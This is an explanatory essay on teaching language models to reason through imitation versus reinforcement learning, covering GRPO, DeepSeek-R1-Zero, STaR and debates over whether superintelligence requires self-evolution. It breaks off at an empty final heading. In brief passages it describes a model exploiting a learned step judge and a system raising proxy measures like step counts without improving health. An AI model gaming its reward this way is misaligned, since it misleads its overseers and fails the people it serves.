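# Self-evolution versus human examples in training reasoning models, and whether superintelligence requires it

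## Two ways to teach a model to reason

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate work before it gives an answer. Developers can teach a model to do this by training it to reproduce solutions that people have written. They can also have it learn by trial and error, giving it problems and rewarding only the attempts that end in the right answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek drew wide attention to this second method in January 2025 with a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that they skipped the usual training on worked solutions, and the model's accuracy on a US mathematics contest still rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. People disagree about whether a machine far beyond human ability would have to learn by trial and error, and the answer depends on the details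 of both methods.

### Learning from text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a given text. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities, to make the tokens that actually came next in a huge body of text more likely. This is called next-token prediction, and a model with no other training is called a base model. The base model behind R1-Zero, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, according to the longer preprint of the same work, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

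A base model is trained only to continue text. Given an exam question, it may write an answer or more exam questions, since either could follow on a web page. It can still do a fair amount of mathematics when prompted to work in steps, and a simple instruction like "Let's think step by step" often improves its answers. The text a model writes before its final answer is called its chain of thought. It helps because the model predicts each token from the text before it, so it can use a subtotal it wrote on an earlier line.

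Supervised fine-tuning makes this way of working the default. Developers collect questions with good answers, which for reasoning means full worked solutions, and train the model further to reproduce them token by token. The quantity that training pushes up is the average, over all tokens in the solution, of

log p(token | the question and all earlier tokens of the solution)

Supervised fine-tuning applies the pretraining objective to a small, carefully chosen set of texts. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024), puts the whole family of training methods into one form. Each method moves the parameters in the direction that makes a token more likely, scaled by a coefficient. In supervised fine-tuning the coefficient is 1 for every token, so the key idea of a proof gets the same weight per token as a stray "therefore". Quality is judged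 only when people choose the examples.

### Learning from a mark

In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers itself, and a score determines whether each one becomes more or less likely. An outcome reward scores only the final result, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A process reward scores every step. DeepSeek tried process rewards and abandoned them because its researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and harder to judge whether a given step was right. The model could also exploit a learned judge of steps.

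The score for an outcome reward comes from a verifier, a procedure that checks whether a result is right. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Mroueh (2025) distinguishes between checking correctness, such as by matching an answer against a known one, running code against tests, and applying simple format constraints. DeepSeek's reasoning questions included 26,000 mathematics questions whose answers were numbers, expressions or equations, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, and 17,000 programming contest problems. The company left out mathematical proofs because it had no good way to check whether they were correct.

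Even a mechanical verifier can take work to build. DeepSeek gathered 7,655 contest problems whose official tests were not public, so it had an earlier model write programs to generate candidate tests. It threw out tests that correct human submissions failed and, from the rest, kept those that exposed faulty submissions.

One method falls between imitation and reinforcement. A developer samples answers from a model, keeps the correct ones, and fine-tunes the model on them, which amounts to a coefficient of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier paper from the company, compared two versions of this method on a small model. In one, all the answers came from the starting model; in the other, fresh answers came from the model as it changed. The two did about equally well early on, but the version with fresh answers later pulled clearly ahead, which suggests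 that a model's old answers become less useful for training as the model changes.

### How GRPO works

*DeepSeekMath* also introduced the algorithm that DeepSeek later used for R1-Zero, Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each question it runs as follows.

1. The current model writes 16 answers. It draws each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the answers differ.
2. The verifier scores each answer.
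3. The program subtracts the mean of the 16 scores from each score.
4. It divides the result by the standard deviation of the 16 scores. The outcome is the answer's advantage.
5. The update raises the probability of every token in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it in an answer with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

In short:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

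Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The mean score is 4/16 = 0.25. The standard deviation of scores that are all 0 or 1 is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers, so here it is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73 and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The four positive advantages and the twelve negative ones add up to zero, as they must. (These figures divide by the group size in computing the standard deviation, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does in its statement of the algorithm. Dividing by 15 would give +1.68 and −0.56.)

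Mroueh's general formulas are √((1 − p)/p) for a correct answer and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a wrong one. For a group of 16, they give the following values.

| Correct answers | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | 0.24 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 12 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
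| 15 | 0.24 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | none to score |

A rare success on a hard question has a large effect on the model, and so does a rare failure on an easy one. When all 16 answers are right, or all 16 are wrong, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the reward on that question. (The formula would divide zero by zero in this case, so programmers add a small constant to the denominator.) *Goldilocks RL* (2026) shows that the overall strength of the signal from a question scales with √(p(1 − p)), the same quantity as the standard deviation in the table, and peaks when the model succeeds half the time.

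In addition to the score of 0 or 1, DeepSeek gave R1-Zero an equally weighted format reward for putting its chain of thought between the prescribed markers. Once all 16 answers follow the format, they all receive the same bonus, so subtracting the mean removes it.

The group mean replaces a computationally demanding part of an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict how well a half-written answer will score. That prediction is difficult when a long chain of thought may reverse itself near the end. GRPO's main advantage over PPO seems to be convenience, since PPO came close to GRPO after careful tuning in DeepSeek's own comparison on a mathematics benchmark.

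Two mechanisms keep the updates from going too far, and the first is clipping. DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time and updated the model 16 times on successive portions of them, so by the last portion the model differed slightly from the one that had written the answers. The algorithm tracks the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. When that ratio has moved past a set limit in the direction the advantage favours, the token stops contributing to the update. Guo and colleagues report that a tight limit discards the signal from many tokens, while a loose one can make training unstable. For the first round of reinforcement learning on the later model DeepSeek-R1, they chose a very loose limit, which let a token in a correct answer become up to 11 times as likely before clipping took effect.

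The other brake is a penalty for drifting from a reference model, which is a saved copy of the model. The more the current model's probabilities diverge from the reference's, the more the program subtracts from the objective. DeepSeek gave this penalty a small weight, 0.001, and replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps in a run of 10,400. Because the reference kept changing, the penalty slowed R1-Zero's drift but didn't limit how far it could eventually go. Some later papers omit the penalty. *AgentMath* (2025) drops it to encourage exploration and also loosens the upper clipping limit, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) leaves it out too.

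Mroueh proves that, in an idealised version of GRPO with a 0-or-1 reward and a fixed reference model, repeated rounds raise the success rate on a question above the reference model's. The proof requires the starting rate to be greater than zero, however small.

GRPO can be used with human examples. In 2024 DeepSeek applied it to a model that had already been fine-tuned with supervision, and scored the answers with a learned reward model. R1-Zero was different because DeepSeek both applied GRPO directly to a base model, without first training it on worked solutions, and scored the answers with rule-based verifiers.

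### One problem, taught both ways

To find x² + 1/x² when x + 1/x = 3, a person might write, "Square both sides to get x² + 2 + 1/x² = 9. Subtract 2. The answer is 7."

Supervised fine-tuning on this solution raises the probability of each of its tokens. Suppose the model tends to forget the middle term when it squares a sum, and so answers 9. Training on the human solution corrects this error directly, because it makes "2" more likely right after "x² +". This works even if the model has never solved such a problem. But the model also learns the solution's other habits, such as being brief and stopping without checking. It learns to square both sides, and since probabilities sum to one, other openings become less likely, including solving the quadratic equation for x, which would also work. In their preprint, Guo and colleagues similarly criticize human solutions in general for often leaving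 out the reflection and checking that a model would benefit from seeing.

Now suppose that the model makes 16 attempts and gets feedback only on whether each final answer is right. Four attempts reach the correct answer, 7. In two of them, the model squares both sides. In another, it solves the quadratic, finds x = (3 + √5)/2, and computes both squares explicitly. In the last, it gets 9, tries a decimal value for x, finds that the numbers disagree, and goes back to find the missing 2. Every token in these four attempts gets an advantage of +1.73, and every token in the other twelve gets −0.58, including those in correct lines. The training makes the model a little more likely to do the various things it happened to do before reaching 7, including checking its work, but the feedback doesn't show that it tends to forget the middle term.

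Because the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, it can reinforce a method that no one thought to demonstrate. It can also reinforce useless steps. If the fourth attempt had included a page of irrelevant factoring before reaching the right answer, the factoring would have earned +1.73 too, and so would a lucky guess. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed DeepSeek's paper for *Nature*, pointed out in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that the reward goes to dead ends and tangents as well as useful steps, so a right answer is poor evidence that the model has learned a sound process. Averaged over many thousands of questions, helpful steps should appear in correct answers more often than unhelpful ones. The method relies on that difference, which is little evidence of whether the steps in any single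 chain of thought were useful.

### Superintelligence and the dispute

A superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined it in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, is an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among those fields, along with creativity in science. Bostrom left open what such an intellect would be made of. He excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects, even though they can do things no individual can. The definition demands breadth, so a program that beats everyone at chess and does nothing else falls far short of it, and so would one that surpassed all mathematicians but wrote mediocre history.

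The breadth of tasks also affects the choice of training method, because verifiers are common in some fields but scarce in others. Guo and colleagues expect machines to surpass people on any task that a verifier can evaluate, but concede that a dependable reward is hard to construct for tasks such as writing.

Proponents of self-evolution argue that a model trained to reproduce human reasoning is limited by its examples. If that holds in every field, they argue, superintelligence requires a system that learns to reason from its own trial and error. Critics reply that human examples need not impose such a limit, and that trial and error itself depends heavily on what the base model learned from human text. They add that trial and error without examples is wasteful and unreliable, and produces reasoning that is hard to read.

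## What counts as self-evolution and what counts as a human prior

In self-evolution, a model improves by training on its own attempts, selected by reward, without human-written chains of thought. This excludes fine-tuning on textbook solutions and training on a stronger model's outputs. But the definition doesn't specify who wrote the problems, who supplied the answers or what text the model learned from beforehand, so two systems that meet it can depend on human input to very different degrees.

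DeepSeek's wording on this point has changed. Its first report on R1-Zero described developing reasoning "without any supervised data", a phrase that *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes in a reconstruction of the project. The revised preprint, *DeepSeek-R1*, claims only "minimal reliance on human labeling efforts". The later wording is the accurate one, because R1-Zero trained on questions that came with answers.

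A human prior is any information from people that shapes how a model solves problems, from its training text to the choice of reward. (In statistics, a prior is what one assumes before looking at the data.) DeepSeek uses the term more narrowly, for human habits of reasoning that a model learns from worked examples. Guo and colleagues use this narrower sense when they describe R1-Zero's exploration as "independent of human priors", although R1-Zero had many human priors in the wider sense.

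### Where human information enters

People can put information into a reasoning model at seven main points, and R1-Zero drew on the first five.

- Pretraining text gives the base model its language, its facts and a great many examples of people reasoning.
- Questions determine what the model practises. R1-Zero's mathematics questions ranged from regional contests to international Olympiads. DeepSeek's training set also had bugs from real software projects, brain teasers from the web and puzzles that programs had generated.
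- Reference answers determine what the verifier accepts. Each mathematics question came with one.
- The verifier embodies people's decisions about what to reward, such as the final answer alone.
- The prompt template is the fixed text around each question. R1-Zero's told the model to reason first and then answer, in separately marked passages. DeepSeek deliberately kept advice on how to reason out of it.
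- Worked examples show how to get to an answer, either in the prompt or as material for fine-tuning.
- Preference labels record which of two answers is better. For the later model R1, DeepSeek collected 66,000 such comparisons of helpfulness, but its model DeepSeek-V3 made the judgements, so human taste came in second-hand.

Developers also steer training runs while they are in progress. At about step 8,200 of R1-Zero's training, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both accuracy and answer length jumped. Yet *DeepSeek-R1* credits the growth in length solely to "intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". Although no one taught the model to write longer answers, DeepSeek chose when to raise the limit.

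### What R1-Zero's base model had learned from

R1-Zero started from a base model that had completed pretraining but not post-training, the later stage that usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes R1-Zero as relying on reinforcement learning "from an untrained base model", which a reader could easily take to mean a network with random weights. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of R1's chains of thought, correctly places pretraining before reinforcement learning. The name R1-Zero may add to the confusion, because AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, did start from random weights.

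Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the pretraining text included a substantial amount of mathematics and code, so the base model had been trained on a significant volume of reasoning. They credit this exposure with the model's ability to produce plausible candidate solutions, which reinforcement learning could then pick out and improve.

DeepSeek also discloses that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, from which the base model may have learned indirectly. DeepSeek says it did not add such text on purpose, but OpenAI had fine-tuned models on human demonstrations, so R1-Zero may have picked up some of the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those pages.

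The base model's behaviour shows traces of this reading. DeepSeek had presented a sudden rise in R1-Zero's use of the word "wait" as an "aha moment", a sign that the model had learned to reconsider its work. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition questions, using R1's prompt template. The base model already wrote "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem" without any reinforcement learning, though less often than R1-Zero.

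By a rough count, at most 1.4% of the tokens R1-Zero learned from were its own. Its reinforcement learning run had 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. Even if every answer had reached the maximum length, they would have totaled 0.21 trillion tokens, compared with 14.8 trillion in pretraining. Token share is a crude measure of influence, though, because that small share produced all of R1-Zero's large gain in contest accuracy.

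### Five hard cases

AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from the rules and games against itself, comes closest to self-evolution without human priors, but people still supplied the rules and designed the program.

R1-Zero also meets the definition of self-evolution, but it could make useful attempts from the start only because of what it had learned from human text.

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) also did without human questions and reference answers. A model wrote its own programming problems, and a Python interpreter computed the answers. People still supplied the pretrained model, the interpreter, three types of problem, the prompts and one trivial seed program.

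STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, is harder to place. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, started with GPT-J, a pretrained model with 6 billion parameters, and a large set of questions with known answers. For each kind of task they wrote a prompt containing a few worked examples, ten in the case of everyday-knowledge questions. The method then repeats a loop:

1. The model answers every question, writing out its reasoning in the manner of the examples.
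2. The program keeps the chains of thought that reach the known answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the program reveals the answer and asks for reasoning that leads to it.
4. The program fine-tunes the original GPT-J on all the reasoning that ended in a correct answer, and the improved model starts the next round.

Without the third step, the loop stalls on questions the model never gets right. The program removes the hint before fine-tuning, so the model trains on the reasoning as if it had found it unaided. R1-Zero's training used reference answers only to score the model's reasoning, whereas this step of STaR uses them to help produce it.

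STaR improved GPT-J substantially from a few human-written examples. With examples in the prompt but no further training, GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right. After 16 rounds of STaR, its accuracy on sums of up to five digits was 89.5%. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J trained with STaR scored 72.5%, about the same as a fine-tuned model 30 times its size. The model wrote all the reasoning in its fine-tuning data, but it followed the pattern of the human examples. STaR therefore doesn't meet a strict reading of "without human-written chains of thought", and it is more useful to describe it as self-evolution that starts from a few human examples.

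The last case is a model distilled from R1-Zero, meaning one trained to reproduce R1-Zero's outputs. It imitates chains of thought that no person wrote. This isn't self-evolution, because the model learns from another model's attempts instead of its own, but it could still pick up any method that R1-Zero had discovered.

DeepSeek used a similar method to make the cold-start data for R1, the small set of worked examples the model learned from before reinforcement learning. According to Guo and colleagues, the company sampled R1-Zero's solutions to thousands of problems and kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more of it to match, and people checked the results. The company did this mainly for commercial reasons, because users prefer reasoning that sounds like a person thinking aloud. R1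 tends to write "I" where R1-Zero writes "we" or avoids the first person. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* describes this data as designed with human priors, but R1-Zero generated much of the content and people mostly changed its style. Comparing R1 with R1-Zero is therefore a poor test of whether human methods of reasoning help or hurt.

### A ladder of human supervision

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) sorts training methods by what people must keep supplying while a model learns. It uses a reward axis, for where the feedback comes from, and an experience axis, for who determines the tasks and the environments (the settings a model acts in, such as a code interpreter or a game). Together these give five levels, from L0 to L4.

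| Level | What people no longer need to supply | What they still supply | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing on either axis | An answer, test or judgement for each question | Checking mathematics against an answer key |
| L1 | A new judgement for each attempt | Standards, built into a reusable judge | A reward model trained on human preferences |
| L2 | Human judgement as the main source of reward | Most tasks and environments | A proof checker's verdict, or a majority vote among the model's own answers |
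| L3 | A continuing supply of tasks and environments | Broad goals, limits and starting conditions | A system that generates both software environments and tasks to do in them |
| L4 | Upkeep of the tasks and the evaluator | Intent, safety constraints and independent oversight | No complete example |

DeepSeek-R1's answer checking is at L0, the lowest level. A program marks the answers, but every new question needs its own answer or set of tests, so Yang and colleagues count it as supervision of each instance. R1-Zero also belongs at L0 because it had the same kind of reward. A proof checker is at L2 because it can judge any number of new proofs by the same fixed rules. Absolute Zero falls between L3 and L4 because its problems change as the model improves, but the Python interpreter stays the same.

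Some of the placements are debatable. VeriFree, which rewards a chain of thought for making the reference answer more probable, is at L2, although it needs a reference answer for every question, as R1 does. Yang and colleagues concede that writing a separate answer for each task is close to L0. They also list STaR among the methods that generate tasks, though they note that its questions stay fixed and only the reasoning is new.

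A larger limitation is that the ladder doesn't measure how much human knowledge went into a system, as Yang and colleagues say explicitly. Absolute Zero therefore ranks near the top even though its base model was trained on large amounts of human text. AlphaGo Zero, which learned from no human games, would probably rank about the same, because it also generates its own practice within fixed rules.

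### What the narrow and broad claims require

The claim that superintelligence requires self-evolution has two versions. The narrow version is that superintelligence requires learning to reason without imitating human-written chains of thought. This rules out only one of the seven human inputs, worked examples. People can still supply the questions, reference answers, verifier, template and preference labels, so a model can meet this condition at L0, as R1-Zero does.

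R1-Zero meets the narrow claim's condition only if the claim excludes pretraining. A model that learns to predict the next token of a textbook solution is imitating human reasoning, and R1-Zero's base model did this on a huge scale. DeepSeek evidently has the training after pretraining in mind. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that the key to unlocking it is hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power rather than large-scale human annotation.

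The broad claim is that superintelligence requires learning mainly from the system's own experience, with little or no human data of any kind. This rules out worked examples, preference labels, and nearly all human-written questions and reference answers, so the system must reach at least L3. It also rules out most or all of the pretraining text, though the ladder has no level for removing that text. The claim allows a human-designed verifier if, like the rules of Go, it can score unlimited attempts without new data from people.

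Zhao and colleagues suggest that a system that has surpassed people may learn little from tasks they set, which is a reason for part of the broad claim. Their own model meets the claim's condition on questions but not the one on pretraining. Of the five cases above, only AlphaGo Zero meets all the claim's conditions, and it can only play Go.

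## The argument that superintelligence requires self-evolution, and who makes it

The claim that superintelligence requires self-evolution rests on four premises. Proponents seldom state all four together, and they differ over how far each one goes.

1. A model that learns to reason by imitating people cannot get far beyond the human level.
2. Human-written examples narrow what the model can find in later training.
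3. Reward alone leads a model to better strategies, including some that people did not supply.
4. Developers can extend this method to every field that superintelligence needs.

The conclusion is that superintelligence requires self-evolution. Anyone defending the broad claim must also show that pretraining on ordinary human writing limits a model's abilities.

### Useful, sufficient or necessary

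If reward leads to better strategies (premise 3), self-evolution is useful. If developers can also extend it to every field (premise 4), and the strategies keep improving until they are far better than those of the best experts, it is sufficient for superintelligence. But its success can't show that it is necessary, just as the success of airliners doesn't show that ships can't cross the Atlantic.

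The case for necessity has to rest on the first two premises. If imitation caps a model near the human level (premise 1), fine-tuning on human solutions isn't enough by itself. But developers can follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, so the argument also has to rule out the combination. Premise 2 is meant to do this, but "narrow" is too weak a word, because a model that starts out favouring human methods may only take longer to find a better one. For self-evolution to be necessary, human examples would have to permanently prevent a model from finding some strategies, and superintelligence would have to depend on those strategies. In Mroueh's idealised proof, GRPO improves on any starting success rate above zero, so the examples would have to make success so rare that the model never succeeds during training.

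Even then, other routes remain, such as large groups of cooperating models or a training method no one has invented yet. The argument therefore relies on a fifth, unstated premise that no other route works. A single working alternative would refute the conclusion, even if self-evolution also worked well.

| Premises that hold | What follows | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| 3: reward finds better strategies | Self-evolution is useful in some fields | Whether it works in the others |
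| 3 and 4: it also extends to every field | Self-evolution is sufficient, if the strategies get good enough | Whether another route works too |
| 1: imitation has a cap | Imitation alone is not enough | Whether imitation followed by reinforcement learning is enough |
| 1 and a strong form of 2: examples also do permanent harm | The combination is not enough either | Whether some other route works |
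| All of the above except 3 and 4, and no other route works | Self-evolution is necessary | Whether it is sufficient |

Superintelligence spans nearly every field, so a result in one field can't settle whether it requires self-evolution. Suppose a model learned from human proofs, then from reinforcement learning, and outdid every mathematician. The human examples would have done no permanent harm in mathematics, but the same training method could still stall in medicine or law. The result would be evidence that self-evolution isn't necessary, but not proof.

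The last row of the table leaves out premise 4 because the claim that superintelligence requires self-evolution doesn't depend on it. If human examples cap a model's ability and no one can build a dependable reward for writing history, superintelligence would require self-evolution but still be out of reach, because self-evolution couldn't produce it.

### DeepSeek's narrow version

In the introduction to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek's researchers write that when developers make models replicate human thought, "their performance is inherently capped by the human-provided exemplars", which keeps the models from exploring "superior, non-human-like reasoning pathways". They assert this cap without deriving it. They also object that human-written reasoning is hard to collect at scale and brings in people's cognitive biases. Those two objections would be reasons to prefer another method even if there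 were no cap.

The researchers are more careful about whether examples narrow later learning. They hypothesize that "human-defined reasoning patterns may limit model exploration", and give this as their reason for skipping supervised fine-tuning. In an appendix they say that they "demonstrate" this effect, but they still claim only that fine-tuning "may impede" exploration. They are confident again about the power of reward, writing that, given the right incentives, the model "autonomously develops advanced problem-solving strategies". They don't assert premise 4, since they limit their forecast of superhuman machines to tasks that a verifier can evaluate.

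DeepSeek comes closest to the conclusion in a passage about distillation. Its researchers had found that a smaller model learned more from R1's outputs than from its own large-scale reinforcement learning. They call distillation economical and effective, but say that going beyond human intelligence "may still require more powerful base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning". This is weaker than the narrow claim because it is hedged and because it gives equal weight to better base models, which DeepSeek trains on human text. The passage also contrasts these methods with distillation rather than with training on human examples. Distillation copies a stronger model, so it can't be how the strongest model was made.

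Elsewhere in the preprint, the researchers call both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning "indispensable" to their training process. Reinforcement learning finds long chains of reasoning that human annotators would leave unexplored, and fine-tuning handles tasks such as creative writing, for which the researchers have no reliable reward. A superintelligence would have to write well, so by DeepSeek's account of its methods, a developer of one would still need supervised examples for now.

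### The broad version

The broad claim has roots in an older view of how AI research makes progress, which Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped pioneer reinforcement learning, put forward in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton wrote that seventy years of research show that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". With a fixed amount of computing power, adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. But the cost of computation falls exponentially, so researchers have far more computing power soon after a typical project ends. In rough notes on the essay, the physicist Michael Nielsen, who calls himself an interested non-expert, summarises the pattern as search and learning repeatedly outperforming expert knowledge.

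This is a generalisation about which methods have worked best, so it doesn't address whether superintelligence requires them. It is also hard to apply to language models. Sutton was criticising researchers who build their own understanding of a field into a program. Pretraining on text absorbs a lot of human knowledge, but it is also a general method that improves with more computation, so either side could cite the essay.

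Sutton later turned to training data with David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) write that imitating people, "in isolation", "likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence across many important topics and tasks". One reason they give is that developers have used up, or soon will use up, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong system. A shortage would make another source of data valuable, but it wouldn't show that the data already collected does any harm.

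They also argue that new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs lie beyond current human understanding, so existing human data cannot capture them. That is true almost by definition of an unproved theorem. But a model trained on existing proofs might still prove it, because new theorems follow from known ones, and mathematicians find them after years of studying other people's work. The argument therefore also depends on premise 1, that imitation teaches a model only what its examples contain.

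Silver and Sutton's argument about rewards goes further than DeepSeek's. Developers often train a model on people's opinions of its answers. Silver and Sutton say this usually leads to an "impenetrable ceiling", because the system can't discover strategies that its raters don't appreciate. They propose using grounded rewards instead, which measure the effects of an action. For example, a person who eats a cake and reports that it was tasty supplies a grounded reward, but an expert who approves the recipe after only reading it does not. People can therefore still take part in training, as long as they report the consequences of the system's actions.

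Silver and Sutton warn that a system trained to match the answers of human experts may inherit the experts' mistakes. They also cite DeepSeek's work as an early success of the approach they favour, although R1-Zero's mathematics reward came from matching reference answers. The risk is small in contest mathematics, where the reference answers are nearly always right, but it would be serious in a science where the experts are wrong.

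To illustrate the danger, they suggest that a system trained on human reasoning 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. Each advance took hypotheses and experiments, and without contact with the world a system becomes an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge". This is a strong argument that a superintelligence would need to test its ideas, but a weaker one against human examples. The physicists who went beyond Newton first learned his mechanics from teachers and books, then learned more from experiment. Anyone claiming that superintelligence requires self-evolution would have to rule out this combination.

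Silver and Sutton don't exclude human data. They want systems to learn "predominantly" from experience, and they note that the two aren't exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience that includes people. Their leading example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs that a computer can check. It started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more. Only about 0.1% of the proofs were human, so AlphaProof fits the broad claim's emphasis on experience. But because it learned from worked human solutions first, it gives little support to the idea that such solutions hold a system back.

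### Extending reward to every field

Silver and Sutton defend premise 4 by pointing out that the world is full of measurable signals, such as costs, exam results, heart rates, crop yields and carbon dioxide levels. They sketch a system for choosing among them, in which a user states a goal such as "improve my fitness" and a neural network turns it into a reward by combining heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The system then uses the user's satisfaction to correct the network, so a small amount of human feedback guides a large amount of learning. They believe current technology, with the right algorithms, is already a powerful enough foundation.

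The proposal covers many more tasks than an answer key does, but step counts and sleep are only stand-ins for fitness, and a system could improve those numbers without improving the person's health. Silver and Sutton expect to correct a bad reward gradually, as people notice trouble, and concede that nothing guarantees perfect alignment with what people want. They accept that autonomous systems acting over long periods would leave people fewer chances to intervene, and that moving away from human ways of thinking may make systems harder to interpret. They count the time needed for physical trials, such as drug trials, as a possible safety benefit, but it would also slow self-evolution in medicine.

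*General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (2022) makes the related argument that training data would remain a fundamental limit even for a system with an ideal design and learning algorithm. Its proposed remedy is better exploration, meaning an active search for informative new data. The limit applies to reinforcement learning as well as supervised learning, so replacing human text with a system's own experience helps only if that experience is diverse enough.

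Absolute Zero, the model that writes its own programming problems, addresses part of this difficulty. A January 2026 WIRED article, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI Models Are Starting To Learn By Asking Themselves Questions*, describes it as learning "in a more human way", nearly the opposite of the non-human reasoning DeepSeek hopes for. Zhao and colleagues' doubt about human tasks concerns a system that has already surpassed people, so it can't show that those tasks are inadequate for building such a system.

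### Two companies betting on the broad claim

Silver now runs a company built on the strongest form of the claim. Ineffable Intelligence, based in London, was founded in November 2025, and Silver became a director in January 2026, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind AI researcher David Silver leaves to found AI startup* (2026). In April it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, Europe's largest ever seed round (a company's first major funding), according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*. Four of the six people hired as "cofounders" had worked at Google DeepMind, three of them with Silver on AlphaStar, a program that played the video game StarCraft II as well as the best humans. In June, when it had no product, the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according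 to Stanciuc (2026) in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*.

Ineffable Intelligence's stated aim is to "make first contact with superintelligence". *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by Sequoia Capital, one of its investors, describes a "superlearner" that will discover everything from basic motor skills to major intellectual breakthroughs through its own experience. The method is "No pre-training. No imitation." This goes well beyond the 2025 essay, which allowed the use of human proofs in AlphaProof. It would also rule out starting from a pretrained base model, as R1-Zero did.

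Silver told WIRED in April 2026 that the usual plan of reaching superintelligence through large language models will fail. In the article, *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, he compares human data to "a kind of fossil fuel" that has provided a shortcut, and systems that learn for themselves to a limitless renewable fuel. The comparison supports moving on from human data more than it supports never using it, since people have used energy from coal to build wind turbines.

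Ineffable's investors make versions of this argument. Index Ventures' *The Superlearner* gives the company's thesis as "the ceiling on intelligence is human knowledge itself", which is premise 1 without DeepSeek's restrictions. *On a Mission to Make First Contact with Superintelligence*, by Sriramagiri, Persson and colleagues, appeals to evolution, which had no earlier intelligence to imitate and only survival as feedback. Evolution shows that intelligence can arise without examples, but it has reached only the human level so far, and it can't show that a process with examples would stop there. The size of the investment isn't evidence for the thesis either, because a venture fund can reasonably back an idea it expects to fail if the possible return is large enough.

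Sutton has founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. They want to build agents (systems that pursue goals) that never stop learning from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's page for a podcast interview with them, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, gives their goal as a trillion-parameter mind that runs on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. Sutton says large language models are about a quarter of intelligence. He considers catastrophic forgetting, a network's tendency to lose old skills as it learns new ones, "totally curable".

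Both founders call synthetic data, meaning training data that a program or model generates, "a big mistake". Their "big world hypothesis", that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, helps explain why. They conclude that whatever an agent has learned is an approximation that it must keep updating. Silver and Sutton had made a more limited objection in 2025, that a strong system soon outgrows any fixed procedure for generating data. That objection doesn't apply to R1-Zero during training, because the model's attempts change as it improves. But R1-Zero doesn't meet Oak Lab's standard, because it stops learning when training ends.

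The big world hypothesis also raises doubts about the approach of Silver's new company. Sequoia Capital's announcement describes Ineffable's system as learning in "a world built to teach it", but if no simulator comes close to the complexity of the real world, skills learned in a built world may transfer poorly. Silver and Sutton, who wrote the 2025 essay together, agree that systems should learn from experience, but they seem to disagree about where that experience should come from.

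### Researchers who reject the argument

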